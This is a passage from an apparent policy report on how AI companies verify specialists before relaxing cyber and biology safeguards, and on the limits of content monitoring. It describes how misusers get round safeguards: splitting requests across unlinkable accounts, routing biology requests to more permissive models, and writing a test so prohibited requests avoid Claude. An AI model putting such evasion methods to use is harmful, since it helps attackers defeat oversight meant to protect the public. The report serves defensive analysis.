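Companies run their strictest checks before relaxing safeguards for specialists. The requirements in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak (its Trusted Access for Cyber programme), Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main requirements |
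|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Photo ID, and business details for organisations; multi-factor log-in; data retention |
| Anthropic, cyber, Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations | Evidence of authorised security work; company-controlled devices; background checks; up to 75 users (Red Team) or 25 (Specialized) |
| OpenAI, Daybreak, individual access | Adults on eligible paid plans in supported regions | Identity check; hardware security key |
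| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations | Background check on the organisation; separate log-ins for users; tracking of employees' use |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Verifiable identity and affiliation; a purpose that fits the institution's mission; controls on insiders |

Several of these rules make it more likely that the person sending requests is the one the company approved. Individuals who already had Daybreak access had until October 1, 2026 to register a hardware security key, a small physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut short the three weeks of attacks with the stolen key, unless the thieves had also obtained its replacement.

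Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, which avoids having unknown people behind one key. Google forbids its partners to share or resell access. Under OpenAI's biology terms, customers do some of the monitoring. They must name someone to oversee use of the programme and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

The exemptions mostly help organisations. Anthropic requires data retention for its cyber programme, but an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can take part without it for internal work. OpenAI has a separate process for organisations that join Daybreak, but individual members of a business workspace still need the hardware key.

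Qualified people can be refused access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic could therefore turn down a hospital's security team because its government might force it to do so. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

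Access for biologists is narrower still. When Anthropic launched its Life Sciences Verification Program, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI has offered its specialised biology model more widely, to eligible organisations around the world, since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

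### What to do about requests that can't be linked

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider that cannot link an attacker's identities cannot reliably stop misuse split into smaller requests by monitoring content alone, if it is to keep false blocks at an acceptable rate. The provider can check identities more strictly, exchange signals with other companies, or accept that it will miss some misuse.

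Stricter identity checks make each extra account more expensive for an attacker. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical biology, so safe access will require retained data and evidence about the account and the institution. In one case that supports this, its classifier had already blocked every exchange about a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and uncovered the covert platform.

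Knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. Many of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases might have passed an identity check if they had lived in a supported country. OpenAI says it does not expect Daybreak's identification requirements to prevent all misuse.

Identity checks are especially hard on people with a good reason to be anonymous. Someone planning to leave a violent partner, or an employee deciding whether to report an employer, may not ask for help if they have to show a passport first. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Other people can't pass the check because they lack an accepted document, are under 18 or live in an unsupported region,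 and they lose access even if they are honest. A determined attacker may still be able to pass by using someone else's identity.

**Sharing signals between companies** addresses attackers who divide a plan between providers, which identity checks at one company can't do. Anthropic already does some of this case by case. It told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found about the virology platform. When it discovered that weapons developers were also using other companies' services, it shared its findings so those companies could act too.

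Companies can share a description of a technique or the details of an account. A description lets another company search its own records without learning anyone's name, but it doesn't show which requests came from the same person. A hashed email address or a payment detail can show that, but sharing it is much worse for privacy. Sharing account details also spreads mistakes. Under the matching rule described above, each company that received a list of 10,000 accounts would wrongly match about 1% of its innocent users. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026, and if it had shared those accounts immediately, other companies might have acted on its errors before it corrected them. A person wrongly banned by every company would also have to appeal to each one.

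Sharing works only if one of the companies notices something worth sharing. The virology platform's operator later arranged for biology requests to go directly to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if prohibited requests reached Claude. If the arrangement worked, Anthropic would have had no refused requests to share.

**Accepting a limit** on linking accounts does the least harm to anonymous users. The provider can still judge messages and conversations, refuse the most dangerous steps to everyone, and group similar requests across accounts. It stops trying to find every patient person who spreads ordinary-looking steps over unconnected accounts. That seems tolerable for minor spam, but it is harder to defend for fraud, where people lose money, and hardest for a weapon that could kill thousands.

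Companies currently ask for strong proof of identity before relaxing safeguards on hacking or biology, and accept that most everyday use will come from people they haven't verified. This seems more proportionate than demanding a passport from everybody, but it protects only against harms that depend on a recognisably dangerous capability. Writing a résumé doesn't require one, so the fraudulent job applicants could have opened a new account for each application without facing these identity checks.

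Freely downloadable models limit what any of these measures can achieve. When people run such a model on their own computers, its developer sees neither their requests nor an account history. A company that hosts the model may keep records, but users can avoid this by running it privately. Anthropic found that one group in China was running such a model privately alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Stricter checks may push more misuse towards downloadable models. How much that matters depends on how far these models lag behind the ones providers can monitor.
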